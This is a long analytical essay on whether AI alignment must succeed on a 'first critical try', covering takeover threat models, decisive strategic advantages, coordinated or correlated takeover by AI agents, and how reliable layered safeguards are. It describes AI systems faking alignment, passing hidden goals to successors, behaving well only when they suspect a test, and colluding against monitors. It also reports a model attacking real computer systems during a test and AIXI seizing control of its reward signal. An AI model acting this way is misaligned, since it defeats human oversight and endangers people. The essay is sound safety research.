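Having only one chance is not very worrying if failure is very unlikely. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, gives the example of buying a bottle of water and taking a sip. The drinker assumes the bottle contains no deadly poison, and anyone who is wrong about that won't learn from the mistake. In a sense, this makes the sip a first critical try, but the assumption is almost certainly true. Carlsmith makes the same point about a small scientific experiment near a supervolcano. If the experiment set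 off an eruption that killed everyone, nobody could do better next time, but the evidence might show that such an eruption was extremely unlikely.

People also sometimes succeed at very difficult things on the first attempt. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing. Engineers generally do this by practising in lower-stakes situations that are similar enough to the real one for them to learn what they need. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew most of the same mission and turned back about 15 kilometres above the Moon's surface.

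Carlsmith thinks the core of the worry about AI is that this method will not work, because no safe situation will be similar enough to the dangerous one. Someone can accept that there will be a first critical try and still reject that claim. Carlsmith also points out that people can learn from failures that are not existential. For example, researchers might catch an AI trying to take over and study what it did.

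He defines the critical moment in terms of a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which one or more AI systems would succeed if they tried to disempower or kill all humans. Until AI systems have this advantage, any takeover attempt would fail, whatever their goals. Once they have it, humanity's survival depends on their choosing not to take over. The first critical try is the first time humanity is in that situation.

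People might not recognise that moment when it came. Getting through it once might not be enough, because a later and more powerful system could have the same advantage. But Carlsmith's definition leaves open how difficult the try would be. The system might be perfectly safe, even if nobody could have been confident of that in advance.

His definition is narrower than Yampolskiy's talk of a single failure. It covers only systems that could take over and might choose to, so it excludes a terrorist who uses an obedient model to design a weapon and a system that does enormous damage by mistake. Those failures could also be final, but the argument about an AI's choices does not show that they would be.

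### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

A takeover could involve more than one AI system. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, which differ in how many AI agents have to seek power and whether they have to cooperate.

| Kind of advantage | What has to happen for disaster | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent |
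| Coordinated | A group of agents agree to take over, and all take part | Rely less on AI agents to restrain other agents, and prevent them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlated | Many agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Very hard to avoid, since blocking coordination is not enough |
| Long-term correlated | Many agents seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

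In most stories about AI takeover, a single system has an advantage over everyone else. Carlsmith does not think this is inevitable, and argues that people should try to ensure no single system is ever in a position to take over the world. This would require power to stay widely distributed and defences to keep improving, which would be hard if one agent started far ahead of the others or could gain power very quickly by copying and improving itself.

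The defences might themselves add to the risk. People may need a superintelligent cybersecurity system to stop a superintelligent hacker, another superintelligent system to supervise an assistant whose actions they cannot understand, and an AI-run army to deter someone else's. If all these systems cooperated with the ones they were supposed to restrain, they could overpower humanity.

Carlsmith thinks some group of agents will probably reach this position if AI development continues unabated, but he sees several ways to prevent or delay it. Some of the defence could come from software that is not an agent, from technology that people can check for themselves, or from human work. In some fields, defence may also be easier than attack. Even a group with enough combined power would need to coordinate, and its members might have no private channel for doing so. Carlsmith considers this a promising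 defence against systems that are only somewhat superhuman, but he is less hopeful about highly superintelligent systems working in settings people can't follow.

AI agents can gain correlated advantages without conspiring. Suppose one agent escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country, and a second agent later does the same in another country without knowing about the first. If such escapes happen often enough and people fail to contain them, humans could lose control altogether, even if the agents are fighting each other.

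A disaster would be unlikely if it required every agent to act at exactly the same moment by chance. The danger grows if they can act over days or weeks, because they can then respond to the same events. A war or natural disaster might make seizing power more attractive to many agents at once. One agent's attempt could also lead others to act, either to share in the gains or to move before people catch the first agent and tighten control over every system. The agents could then end up as allies without having communicated beforehand.

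If the two escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins, but they are unlikely to manage that in a few days. But if people couldn't recover even from attempts spread over years, a looser pattern of bad behaviour would be enough for disaster. The phrase "one chance" fits this long-term case least well, since people would have many opportunities to intervene and would have to miss most of them.

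Carlsmith ends by asking what stops people from seizing power. Nobody today could take over the world without the cooperation of others, but some groups could probably take over their own countries if all their members worked together. We may be confident that they won't partly because of their good intentions and partly because of other obstacles. We should ask which of those obstacles would also restrain AI systems.

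### Two space probes and a line of forts

Carlsmith explains how engineers can get something right the first time. Yudkowsky collects cases in which careful people tried to and failed.

NASA built the Viking 1 lander so that engineers could correct its software by radio, since nobody could go to Mars to repair it. The lander worked on the surface for about six years before its battery began to degrade seriously. On 11 November 1982, engineers sent an update to manage the battery better, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that kept the lander's antenna pointed at Earth. After that, the lander could not receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

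Yudkowsky argues that a built-in means of correction does not remove the underlying difficulty. The radio link was useful, but the lander was still on Mars, and engineers were helpless once a mistake damaged the link itself. He compares this to an aeroplane, which is still heavy even though its wings hold it up. Similarly, an off switch or a channel for retraining an AI may allow many errors to be corrected, but perhaps not one that disables the switch or gives the system a reason to resist retraining.

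NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The leading explanation is that a valve leaked small amounts of fuel and oxidiser vapour during the flight, and that the vapours collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers knew the relevant physics and chemistry almost perfectly, and they had experience from earlier probes. They could test equipment in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but they could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness there.

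Yudkowsky takes this case to show that extensive knowledge can still fall short. The probe got nearly all the way to Mars, which would have been impossible without NASA's tests and theory. He thinks people understand the inside of an AI model far less well than NASA understood valves and fuel. He also thinks the change from a harmless AI to one that could kill everyone is much greater than the change from a vacuum chamber to space.

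Yudkowsky's third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building along its borders in 1929. They had underground railways to protect supplies, and even air conditioning. He believes they would easily have won the kind of battle France fought in the First World War. French commanders, made more confident by experience, left a gap at the Ardennes forest. They wrongly expected an army to need at least three days to cross it, and more probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans crossed the forest quickly, protected from French bombers by their own aircraft, and France fell.

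One reader suggests, in control engineering terms, that errors in all three cases grew faster than people could correct them. Viking's engineers lost their only means of correction. Nobody could see the vapour building up inside Mars Observer. French commanders underestimated how fast the Germans would advance and overestimated how fast they could respond. On this view, the question about AI is whether people can detect and correct a dangerous change in time, which may depend more on its speed than on whether it is smooth or sudden.

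Yudkowsky chose cases that failed, so they show that first attempts can go wrong despite great care, but not how often. In another comment, a former aerospace engineer says that until about 2009, around half of all cubesats (small satellites that universities often build) either never communicated from orbit or stopped within days. The failure rate later fell to about 20 per cent, which the engineer attributes mostly to companies that launched many copies of the same satellite and to parts that had already worked on other people's missions. These figures support Yudkowsky's view that retries matter enormously. They also show that whether a launch counts as a retry depends on how much of the design stays the same.

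Another weakness of the Maginot Line example is that each side in a war has only one try, and Germany's worked. As one reader points out, an AI that secretly plans a takeover may also have only one chance, since people who catch it could shut it down and look for others like it. A single try therefore favours whichever side is better prepared, which is not always the machine.

### Ruin

Yudkowsky borrows the word "ruin" from the mathematics of gambling, where it means a loss that prevents further attempts. A gambler who stakes everything and loses has no money left to bet with, so they can't apply whatever they learned from the loss, as they could if they had staked only a tenth of their money.

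Whether a failure is ruinous depends on who suffers it. NASA lost both probes but could build more. Steven Adler makes this point about spacecraft in general in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He writes that a second attempt takes a few years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. France's defeat ended its attempt to defend its borders, but its allies later freed it, as they freed the Netherlands. Humanity as a whole has no allies that could rescue it.

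People sometimes object that an AI could make many mistakes without killing everyone. Yudkowsky agrees but considers this irrelevant, because a project with many chances to fix small mistakes may still have only one chance to succeed as a whole. A shoe company, for example, can redesign a bad shoe many times, but the company fails when its money and its employees' patience run out. He gives a similar reply to people who expect AI to advance gradually. German battalions also entered France one after another, but the French did not have time to study the first and rebuild their forts before the next arrived.

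Others hope that several superintelligent systems would keep each other in check. Yudkowsky replies that if this plan for avoiding ruin fails, everyone still dies. He also doubts that it would work, because the systems might negotiate an agreement that suited all of them and left nothing for people. In Carlsmith's terms, this would be a coordinated advantage.

Adler considers a simpler plan, in which people detect that alignment has failed and turn the system off before it can escape. He notes that the detection and shutdown would then have to work the first time. He says he is torn, because it seems to him that some plan like this should make people safer.

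His doubt is reasonable. A safeguard isn't useless just because it has to work when it matters. Yudkowsky's argument shows that people cannot declare the problem of ruin solved merely because they have a backup plan. To show that the plan would probably fail, he needs other arguments about how difficult alignment is and how capable a superintelligence would be.

### What people can learn from earlier systems

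Christiano accepts that alignment must work on the first critical try, but he expects experiments before then to teach people a great deal. Researchers can build small-scale versions of alignment failures and try to understand a model's internal workings to a higher standard than current methods meet. He thinks they can also study deception in advance, although Yudkowsky fears that it would hide all the other problems. Christiano reasons that once researchers solve deception, they can study whatever it was hiding, and that if they don't solve it, alignment fails regardless of the other problems.

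Christiano also expects warnings, because developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and this training should weed out systems that hide their abilities. Long before any system could overpower humanity with technology it invented, there should be slightly weaker systems whose abilities people could see. Those systems might already have caused serious harm in more ordinary ways, and they might also have greatly accelerated research, including alignment research. Developers would keep training systems as their intelligence gradually increased, so no method would have to carry over from weak systems to superintelligent ones all at once.

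Christiano thinks an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup, and that little time may pass between weak systems and very strong ones. In most engineering, makers have to fix a product that doesn't work. But AI developers can probably make valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing may force them to solve it until it is too late. In his view, this makes the institutional problem vastly harder without making the scientific problem much harder.

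Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, restates the disagreement in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay. He thinks there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that preparation with weaker systems can substantially change that chance. People can study those systems, use them for alignment research and strengthen the world's defences. The benefit depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. Marks expects only a limited number of rounds of preparation before a catastrophe occurs or people hand over to AI systems that can manage the rest safely. Yudkowsky's essay did not change his mind, because it shows that preparation can fail but not how much it usually helps.

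Jan Leike, who leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, expects AI systems to improve in small enough steps for developers to adapt their safeguards as they go. His *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) describes the team's progress. The team's main test uses one model to try to provoke bad behaviour in another by putting it in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people. A third model judges the result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did much better on this test than Opus 4 had done in May. Leike reports that fairly simple changes to the training data were very effective.

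Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the AI safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, goes further. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he left his job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can get alignment wrong repeatedly, survive and learn from each mistake, which makes the problem less difficult than people feared. He thinks no new model will gain a decisive strategic advantage, because models need enormous amounts of capital, improve slowly during training and have so far progressed very smoothly. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, he writes that he is "not fully convinced" of his thesis but has become more convinced over time.

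His argument is strongest against a unilateral advantage. If many companies have models of similar strength, a new one is unlikely to overpower all the others and the rest of the world. But Carlsmith's other three kinds of advantage do not require any model to be far ahead. They could arise because many systems of similar strength run important parts of the economy and the armed forces.

An AI system too weak to take over the world could also make a later takeover possible. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects AI systems to do much of the work of designing their successors. In his comment on Yudkowsky's essay, he describes a system that pretends to be aligned and gives its successor the same hidden goals. People would then have lost their chance to correct the problem before any system was powerful enough to take over.

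### How much carries over to stronger systems

An AI's behavior in a safe experiment may not show how it would behave in a dangerous situation, partly because the experiment is safe. Yudkowsky compares relying on such an experiment to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. An honest person will return the ten dollars, but so will a thief who is smart enough to wait. Similarly, an AI that is too weak to take over, and understands this, has reason to behave well whether or not it is aligned. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as a gap between the time before an AI can kill everyone and the time after. In a passage that Adler quotes, they write that engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but that those ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try."

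Kokotajlo treats being "first" as a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit faced conditions that no earlier rocket had met. The eleventh flight of an identical capsule to a space station carries different astronauts but is otherwise a repetition. He thinks the first critical try with AI will be fairly close to the rocket, for three reasons:

- Developers usually change many things at once between one model and the next, and even small changes to a rocket's design have caused unexpected failures.
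- A capable system may recognise the difference between a test and a real opportunity to take control.
- A system that works for a long time alongside thousands of copies of itself will meet ideas it never met in testing, and may change its goals.

Unlike a rocket, a superintelligent system may try to work out whether it is being tested. Kokotajlo asks the reader to imagine spacecraft software with a setting that reads "test" until real astronauts are on board. The setting affects many parts of the program, and nobody can read the code to find out how. Engineers would have little confidence in such a spacecraft, however many tests it had passed.

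Recent models more often suspect that they are being tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This weakens test evidence because a model may behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. Anthropic's own figures suggest that this suspicion can affect what a model does. Cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that the company found signs of it influencing a substantive choice in 43 per cent of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

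This problem affects good results more than bad ones. A model that behaves well while suspecting a test might be aligned or merely cautious, but harmful behaviour is still worrying even if the model thought the situation was unreal. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's computer systems during a British government test, a survivable failure that investigators could study afterwards. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

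The incident is also a reason to be cautious about the progress Leike reported in January. Better scores on one set of tests did not prevent a later model from behaving dangerously in another setting. But his team did check whether models scored better because they suspected they were being tested. They found a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 more suspicious and removed it. The final model was less suspicious and less misaligned, so it did not seem to be behaving well mostly because it suspected a test.

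Leike himself doubts that present methods will carry over unchanged. In January he said researchers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what their models produced. Once they no longer understand a model's actions on many tasks, they will have to improve its score on a test that they can't inspect and don't fully trust. He calls alignment under those conditions an unsolved problem. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, likewise told Transformer that many methods start to break down when models are far beyond human ability.

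Increasing power in small steps does not solve this problem by itself. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagines someone who fears that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and therefore tests one with a tenth of its power, then one with a fifth. Safe results from these tests are evidence about full power only if the tester understands what causes ignition and can measure how close each explosion came to it. Similarly, AI researchers would need to know which signs in a weaker model predict that a stronger one will turn against people.

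Leike proposes that people build a system about as good as themselves at alignment research, check its work while they can still understand it, and let it solve the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. Evidence from current models would then have to carry over only to slightly better ones. In a comment, one reader objects that human science is reliable because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, whereas thousands of copies of one model might all make the same subtle mistake. The decision to rely on their work would itself be a critical try.

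Evidence from weaker systems probably carries over best to stronger ones for faults that do not depend on a system's chance of success. Misunderstanding instructions and learning to cheat on a programming task are faults of this kind, and researchers can find them in weaker systems and learn how to correct them. Evidence about whether a system would seize power if it could is much less likely to carry over, because a weak system never has a real opportunity. Experiments can still help if they show what goals a model has, which is why Kokotajlo places much of his hope in methods for reading a model's internal workings. Such methods could reveal a dangerous system in time to correct a failure that would otherwise have been final.

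He describes two broader ways to make a critical try less dangerous. Developers can make it less of a first try by running realistic tests and preventing models from recognising them. They can also make it less critical by adding monitoring and other safeguards, so that one mistake no longer decides the outcome. Both take time, which competing companies may be unwilling to spend. In several war games run by the AI Futures Project, AI systems told company leaders that they could not reliably align the next generation and needed to slow down, and the people playing the leaders overruled them. Before 1940, French commanders similarly ignored some of their own war games, which had suggested that Germany might come through the Ardennes.

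## Does safety have to be perfect?

Yampolskiy's fourth premise is that every security system eventually fails, so nobody can achieve the zero failures that a superintelligent system would require. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when the possible impact is existential. He thinks people can make AI safer but never 100 per cent safe, and that anything less is not enough.

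It is easy to accept that perfect safety is impossible, since few engineers would promise that a machine will never fail. Whether anything less than perfect safety is enough depends on how much risk remains and how that risk changes over time. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 60 per cent chance both fall short of perfect safety, but the difference between them would matter a great deal to most people.

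Yampolskiy takes his standard from fields such as cryptography, where designers judge a system by the worst case. His worst case is a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he reasons that anyone who could control that could also control easier systems. A complete solution would have to handle this case, but it doesn't follow that an incomplete one is worthless.

### How repeated risks add up

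If the chance of a catastrophic failure is 1 per cent every year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 63 per cent, and it approaches certainty as the period gets longer. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* applies the same reasoning to nuclear weapons, but adds the condition that the yearly likelihood must be "nondecreasing".

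If the risk of failure starts at 1 per cent and halves each year, the yearly risks are 1 per cent, 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on. However many years pass, these add up to less than 2 per cent, so the chance of ever having a failure also stays below 2 per cent. The safeguards will probably never fail, even though they are imperfect every year.

The general rule is as follows. Let hₜ be the chance of failure in year t, given that there has been no failure before then. The chance of surviving T years is

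S(T) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

As T increases, S(T) falls to zero if the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … grows without limit, or if failure is certain in some particular year. Otherwise, there is a nonzero chance of never failing, and the chance of ever failing is no greater than the sum. Eventual failure is therefore certain unless the yearly risk falls fast enough for the sum to stay finite. The years don't have to be independent, because each hₜ already takes the earlier years into account.

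A falling risk may still not fall fast enough:

| Yearly risk | Chance of failure within 100 years | Chance of failure eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% | Certain |
| 1%, then ½%, ⅓%, ¼% and so on | 5% | Certain |
| 1%, halving each year but never below 0.01% | 3% | Certain |
| 1%, halving each year without limit | Just under 2% | Just under 2% |

In the second row, failure is mathematically certain eventually, but the chance of it happening within a million years is only about 13 per cent. So even if every safeguard eventually fails, we can infer very little from that about the next century.

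It isn't obvious which row describes AI. Developers may get better at making each system safe while the number of powerful systems grows. If the number doubles every year and the risk from each system halves, the total annual risk doesn't change, and the first row applies. If the risk from each system instead falls by two-thirds every year, the total annual risk falls by a third, and a risk that starts at 1 per cent a year never adds up to more than 3 per cent. The dangerous period might also end. If it lasted ten years at 1 per cent a year, the risk over the whole period would be less than 10 per cent.

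Yampolskiy's examples of picked locks and broken ciphers are good evidence that security risks seldom reach zero. They don't settle whether safety has to be perfect, because they don't show how quickly the risks can fall. A list of defeated protections also leaves out those that people retired before anyone defeated them.

A clean record is little help in estimating a small risk. Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war, and counts sixty-six tails in a row. A run that long has about a 51 per cent chance of occurring if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and a 94 per cent chance if the risk is a tenth of that, so it is weak evidence for either figure over the other. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hellman argues that people can still set bounds. A risk of 1 per cent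 per day is far too high, because war would then be almost certain within a year, and one in a million per year seems too low. Superintelligence doesn't have even this kind of record, because no such system has been built.

### Layers that fail together

One way to lower the yearly risk is layered protection, which uses several safeguards so that harm occurs only if they all fail. A nuclear power station, for example, has reliable equipment, monitoring in case the equipment fails, and emergency procedures in case the monitoring isn't enough. The psychologist James Reason compared such safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

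If three safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time. If they always fail on the same occasions, the figure is 10 per cent, and the second and third safeguards add nothing.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an event that defeats all three safeguards at once, such as the theft of an administrator's password, and that the safeguards otherwise fail independently. If each fails 10 per cent of the time overall, all three fail together about 1.1 per cent of the time, more than ten times as often as if they were fully independent. Adding more safeguards cannot bring the figure below 1 per cent if the same event defeats them too. After the first few safeguards, removing the shared weakness is more useful than adding another.

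Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, look for shared weaknesses among alignment techniques. They compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Developers will not or cannot pay the "safety tax", which is the cost, in money or performance, of making a system safe.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or its capability jumps suddenly.
- Systems begin to pretend to be aligned early in their training.
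- AI systems collude, although people are relying on one to check another.
- Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour. In one experiment, models that had learned to write insecure computer code went on to behave badly in unrelated areas.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour in new situations.

| Technique | How it should work | Conditions that could defeat it |
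|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates the answers using principles that people wrote | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which learns to outperform it | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides and a human judge picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty, then alter it | 2 |
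| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own to pursue | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks among weaker AIs, then train a stronger AI on the results | 2 or 4 |

The last row has two figures because Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

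The first three techniques are the easiest to apply to today's models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. All three assume that checking work is easier than doing it, and all could fail if a model learned early to fake good behaviour. A company that used all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent techniques would give it.

Debate and representation engineering are a better match. A debate might expose a deceptive system that had learned to fool researchers studying its internal activity, and those researchers' work would not depend on two debaters refraining from collusion. Of the listed conditions, only bad behaviour in new situations clearly threatens both techniques. But when Dung and Mai wrote, they knew of no state-of-the-art model trained through debate, and they could not say whether the two techniques would work together.

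Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in theory, but both carry a high safety tax. Companies that fear falling behind are unlikely to accept it, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to try these approaches.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoning about the techniques, not measured failures. Counting conditions gives an unlikely weakness the same weight as a severe one. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception might fail against different deceptions, in which case each would still give some protection when the other failed. The analysis covers only techniques for making the system itself safe. It leaves out monitoring, testing and government controls, which Dung and Mai consider promising as further layers because they work so differently. For example, a model that had fooled its trainers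 might still lack permission to move money or control machinery. The analysis is therefore a strong reason not to rely on training alone, but a much weaker reason to think that every available safeguard would fail at once.

### The doomed climber

The discussion so far has treated an extra safeguard as useless at worst. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that it could be harmful.

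The three philosophers imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be irresponsible, because she will break a few bones if she falls now, but a fall from higher up could kill her.

They apply this to AI using four premises:

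1. A safety failure will occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

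It follows that we shouldn't provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a seemingly absurd conclusion. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Cappelen and colleagues don't extend the argument to all safety measures, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't make scalpels more dangerous in future.

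The first premise is true only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, and Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to expect that it will.

Their first reason is that every safeguard depends on people and devices, such as programmers, regulators and power switches, that can only be made so reliable. This corresponds to the third row of the table of yearly risks, where the risk never falls below a fixed minimum. Failure is then certain eventually, but at a minimum of 0.01 per cent a year, the chance that it has happened would take nearly 7,000 years to reach 50 per cent. So the size of the minimum matters at least as much as its existence. Independent backups can lower it, although they can't remove a weakness that they all share.

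They also argue that, unlike causing damage, ensuring safety requires precision. Hitting a target a tenth of the size can be more than ten times as hard, while almost any careless use of great power does harm. It would therefore be hard to improve safety as fast as the danger grows.

The third reason Cappelen and colleagues give is that even if AI strengthened safety and danger equally, the balance between them would fluctuate, and one bad moment could be enough for disaster. They compare this to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger, where a single lapse by Superman leads to disaster. This is correct for an even contest. If safety starts ten steps ahead of danger, and each year the lead is equally likely to grow or shrink by one step, it will eventually reach zero. But if the lead grows in 60 per cent of years and shrinks in 40 per cent, the chance that it ever reaches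 zero is (40 ÷ 60)¹⁰, or about 1.7 per cent. Fluctuations therefore do not make failure certain if safety tends to increase its lead. Whether it can do so depends on the previous argument, about precision, for which they offer analogies but no measurements.

The second premise holds only up to a point. Cappelen and colleagues note that once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher doesn't make the fall any worse. Likewise, if extinction is the worst outcome, delaying it does no further harm and gives people more years of life. The argument then applies mainly to safeguards that help AI get from a level where failure is survivable to one where it isn't. But they aren't sure that extinction is the worst outcome, since an AI might torture people instead.

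A safeguard that prevents a smaller disaster can increase expected deaths if it allows development to continue. Suppose that without the safeguard, an AI system would kill 10,000 people, and the shock would lead everyone to stop building such systems. With the safeguard, development continues until someone builds a system that could kill a billion people. The safeguard saves lives on average only if the chance of that larger disaster is below one in 100,000.

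But people might not give up after an early disaster. The climber lands on the ground when she falls, whereas an AI disaster would leave the research, the computer chips and the rival companies in place, so the next project could start from near the height where the last one failed. The early disaster would then add 10,000 deaths without preventing the billion. In reply to a related objection, Cappelen and colleagues argue that if their reasoning holds for one climb, it holds for each climb in a series, but this works only if each climb starts from the bottom.

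One of their own examples shows why looking only at the first failure can be misleading. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, since that attack is now on the town, but of course we should save it. They accept this, but answer that with AI nobody can be certain the later disasters will happen whatever we do, and that an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a later one. That is a fair reply, but it makes the case for withholding safeguards depend on how people would respond to the early disaster.

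The third premise is true of some safeguards and false of others. Chalk helps a climber go higher, and according to Nielsen, training on human feedback similarly helped AI advance by making ChatGPT a mass product. Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more funding and so advance faster. But it is hard to see how stronger protection for a power grid would help anyone build a more capable model. A legal limit on AI capability is also a safety measure, and it would be like keeping the climber near the ground. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument.

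They are more doubtful about measures that only reduce the damage after a failure. One worry is that such measures might make the timing of failure less predictable. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the time before failure, so that a failure in year 10 causes 100 units of damage. If failure is equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average date is still year 10, but the average damage is 125 units, because the late failure adds more damage than the early one avoids. But they accept that some measures both make failure less likely and reduce the damage it does. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would make the climb easier and give the climber something to grab as she fell. She would climb higher with them, but might still be safer.

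### When tolerated failures become fatal

Computer security has mostly coped with imperfection by repairing the damage afterwards. In *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox* (2022), the prominent security expert Bruce Schneier warns that this will stop working. He starts from a familiar idea in his field, that complexity makes attack easier and defence harder, and adds that attack technology develops faster than defence technology. People can live with this while each attack does limited damage, but he argues that technology keeps increasing the damage, and that at some point a small group could destroy the species. "And if they can," he writes, "sooner or later they will." He suggests this may explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations.

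Schneier worries about extreme individuals, such as "the six-sigma guy". Taken literally, the phrase describes someone six standard deviations from the average on some trait. That is about one person in a billion, which would mean about eight people alive today. Even an overwhelmingly peaceful society can contain eight people who would use such a weapon.

His post gives biotechnology, nanotechnology, climate change and "maybe someday cyberattack" as examples, but it doesn't mention AI. It supports Yampolskiy's conclusion with a different argument, in which the danger comes, as in Sotos, from people with very destructive tools rather than from a superintelligence.

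"Sooner or later" is another claim about repeated risk. It holds if the number of such people and the chance that each of them tries stay the same or grow. Schneier has a good reason to expect growth, because technology tends to become cheaper and more widely available. But the number of people with access depends partly on policy, and good enough controls could keep it close to zero.

Schneier also assumes that people will keep reacting too late. One reader of the post mentions the Y2K bug, a flaw in how older software stored dates, which programmers around the world fixed before it could do much damage. The example shows that people can act in advance on a very large scale. Y2K was unusually easy, though, because everyone knew the date of the danger and nobody was trying to make the repairs fail.

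### Does an AI system resemble an attacker?

A bridge has to withstand wind and traffic, while a computer system has to withstand attackers who look for its weaknesses. Ordinary engineering may make a superintelligent system safe enough if the system doesn't look for weaknesses in its safeguards. But if it does, a weakness that would seldom matter by accident could be exploited every time.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped create, argues that security engineers have a harder task than bridge engineers. A bridge engineer needs to find one design that stands up, while a security engineer needs one that defeats every attack its opponents can think of. Success is also harder to confirm in security, because surviving every attack so far does not prove that a design will survive the next one.

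Security experts therefore try to think about how a system could fail, a habit known as the "security mindset". *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, uses a password file to show how this differs from ordinary caution. A cautious programmer thinks of ways that someone might steal the file and blocks each one, while a programmer with the security mindset looks for a way to check passwords without storing them, to avoid having to assume that nobody can read the file. The usual solution is to store only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can compare with a new attempt but cannot easily unscramble.

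The cautious programmer adds layers, while the other removes a weakness that the layers share. Sometimes an added layer makes a system less secure. Arbital gives the example of the Enigma cipher machine, whose designers added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels. This made the cipher more complicated, but it also meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself, which greatly helped the codebreakers.

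Arbital accepts that AI safety differs from computer security in one important way, which is that the AI isn't an adversary if everything goes right. The two are still similar because a powerful search for ways to achieve a goal can find flaws that nobody intended. AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, chooses whatever actions will bring it the largest reward signal. Hutter imagined that its creators would control the signal and use it to teach AIXI to behave well. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal from them. It would then be working exactly as specified, with no goal of defeating anyone.

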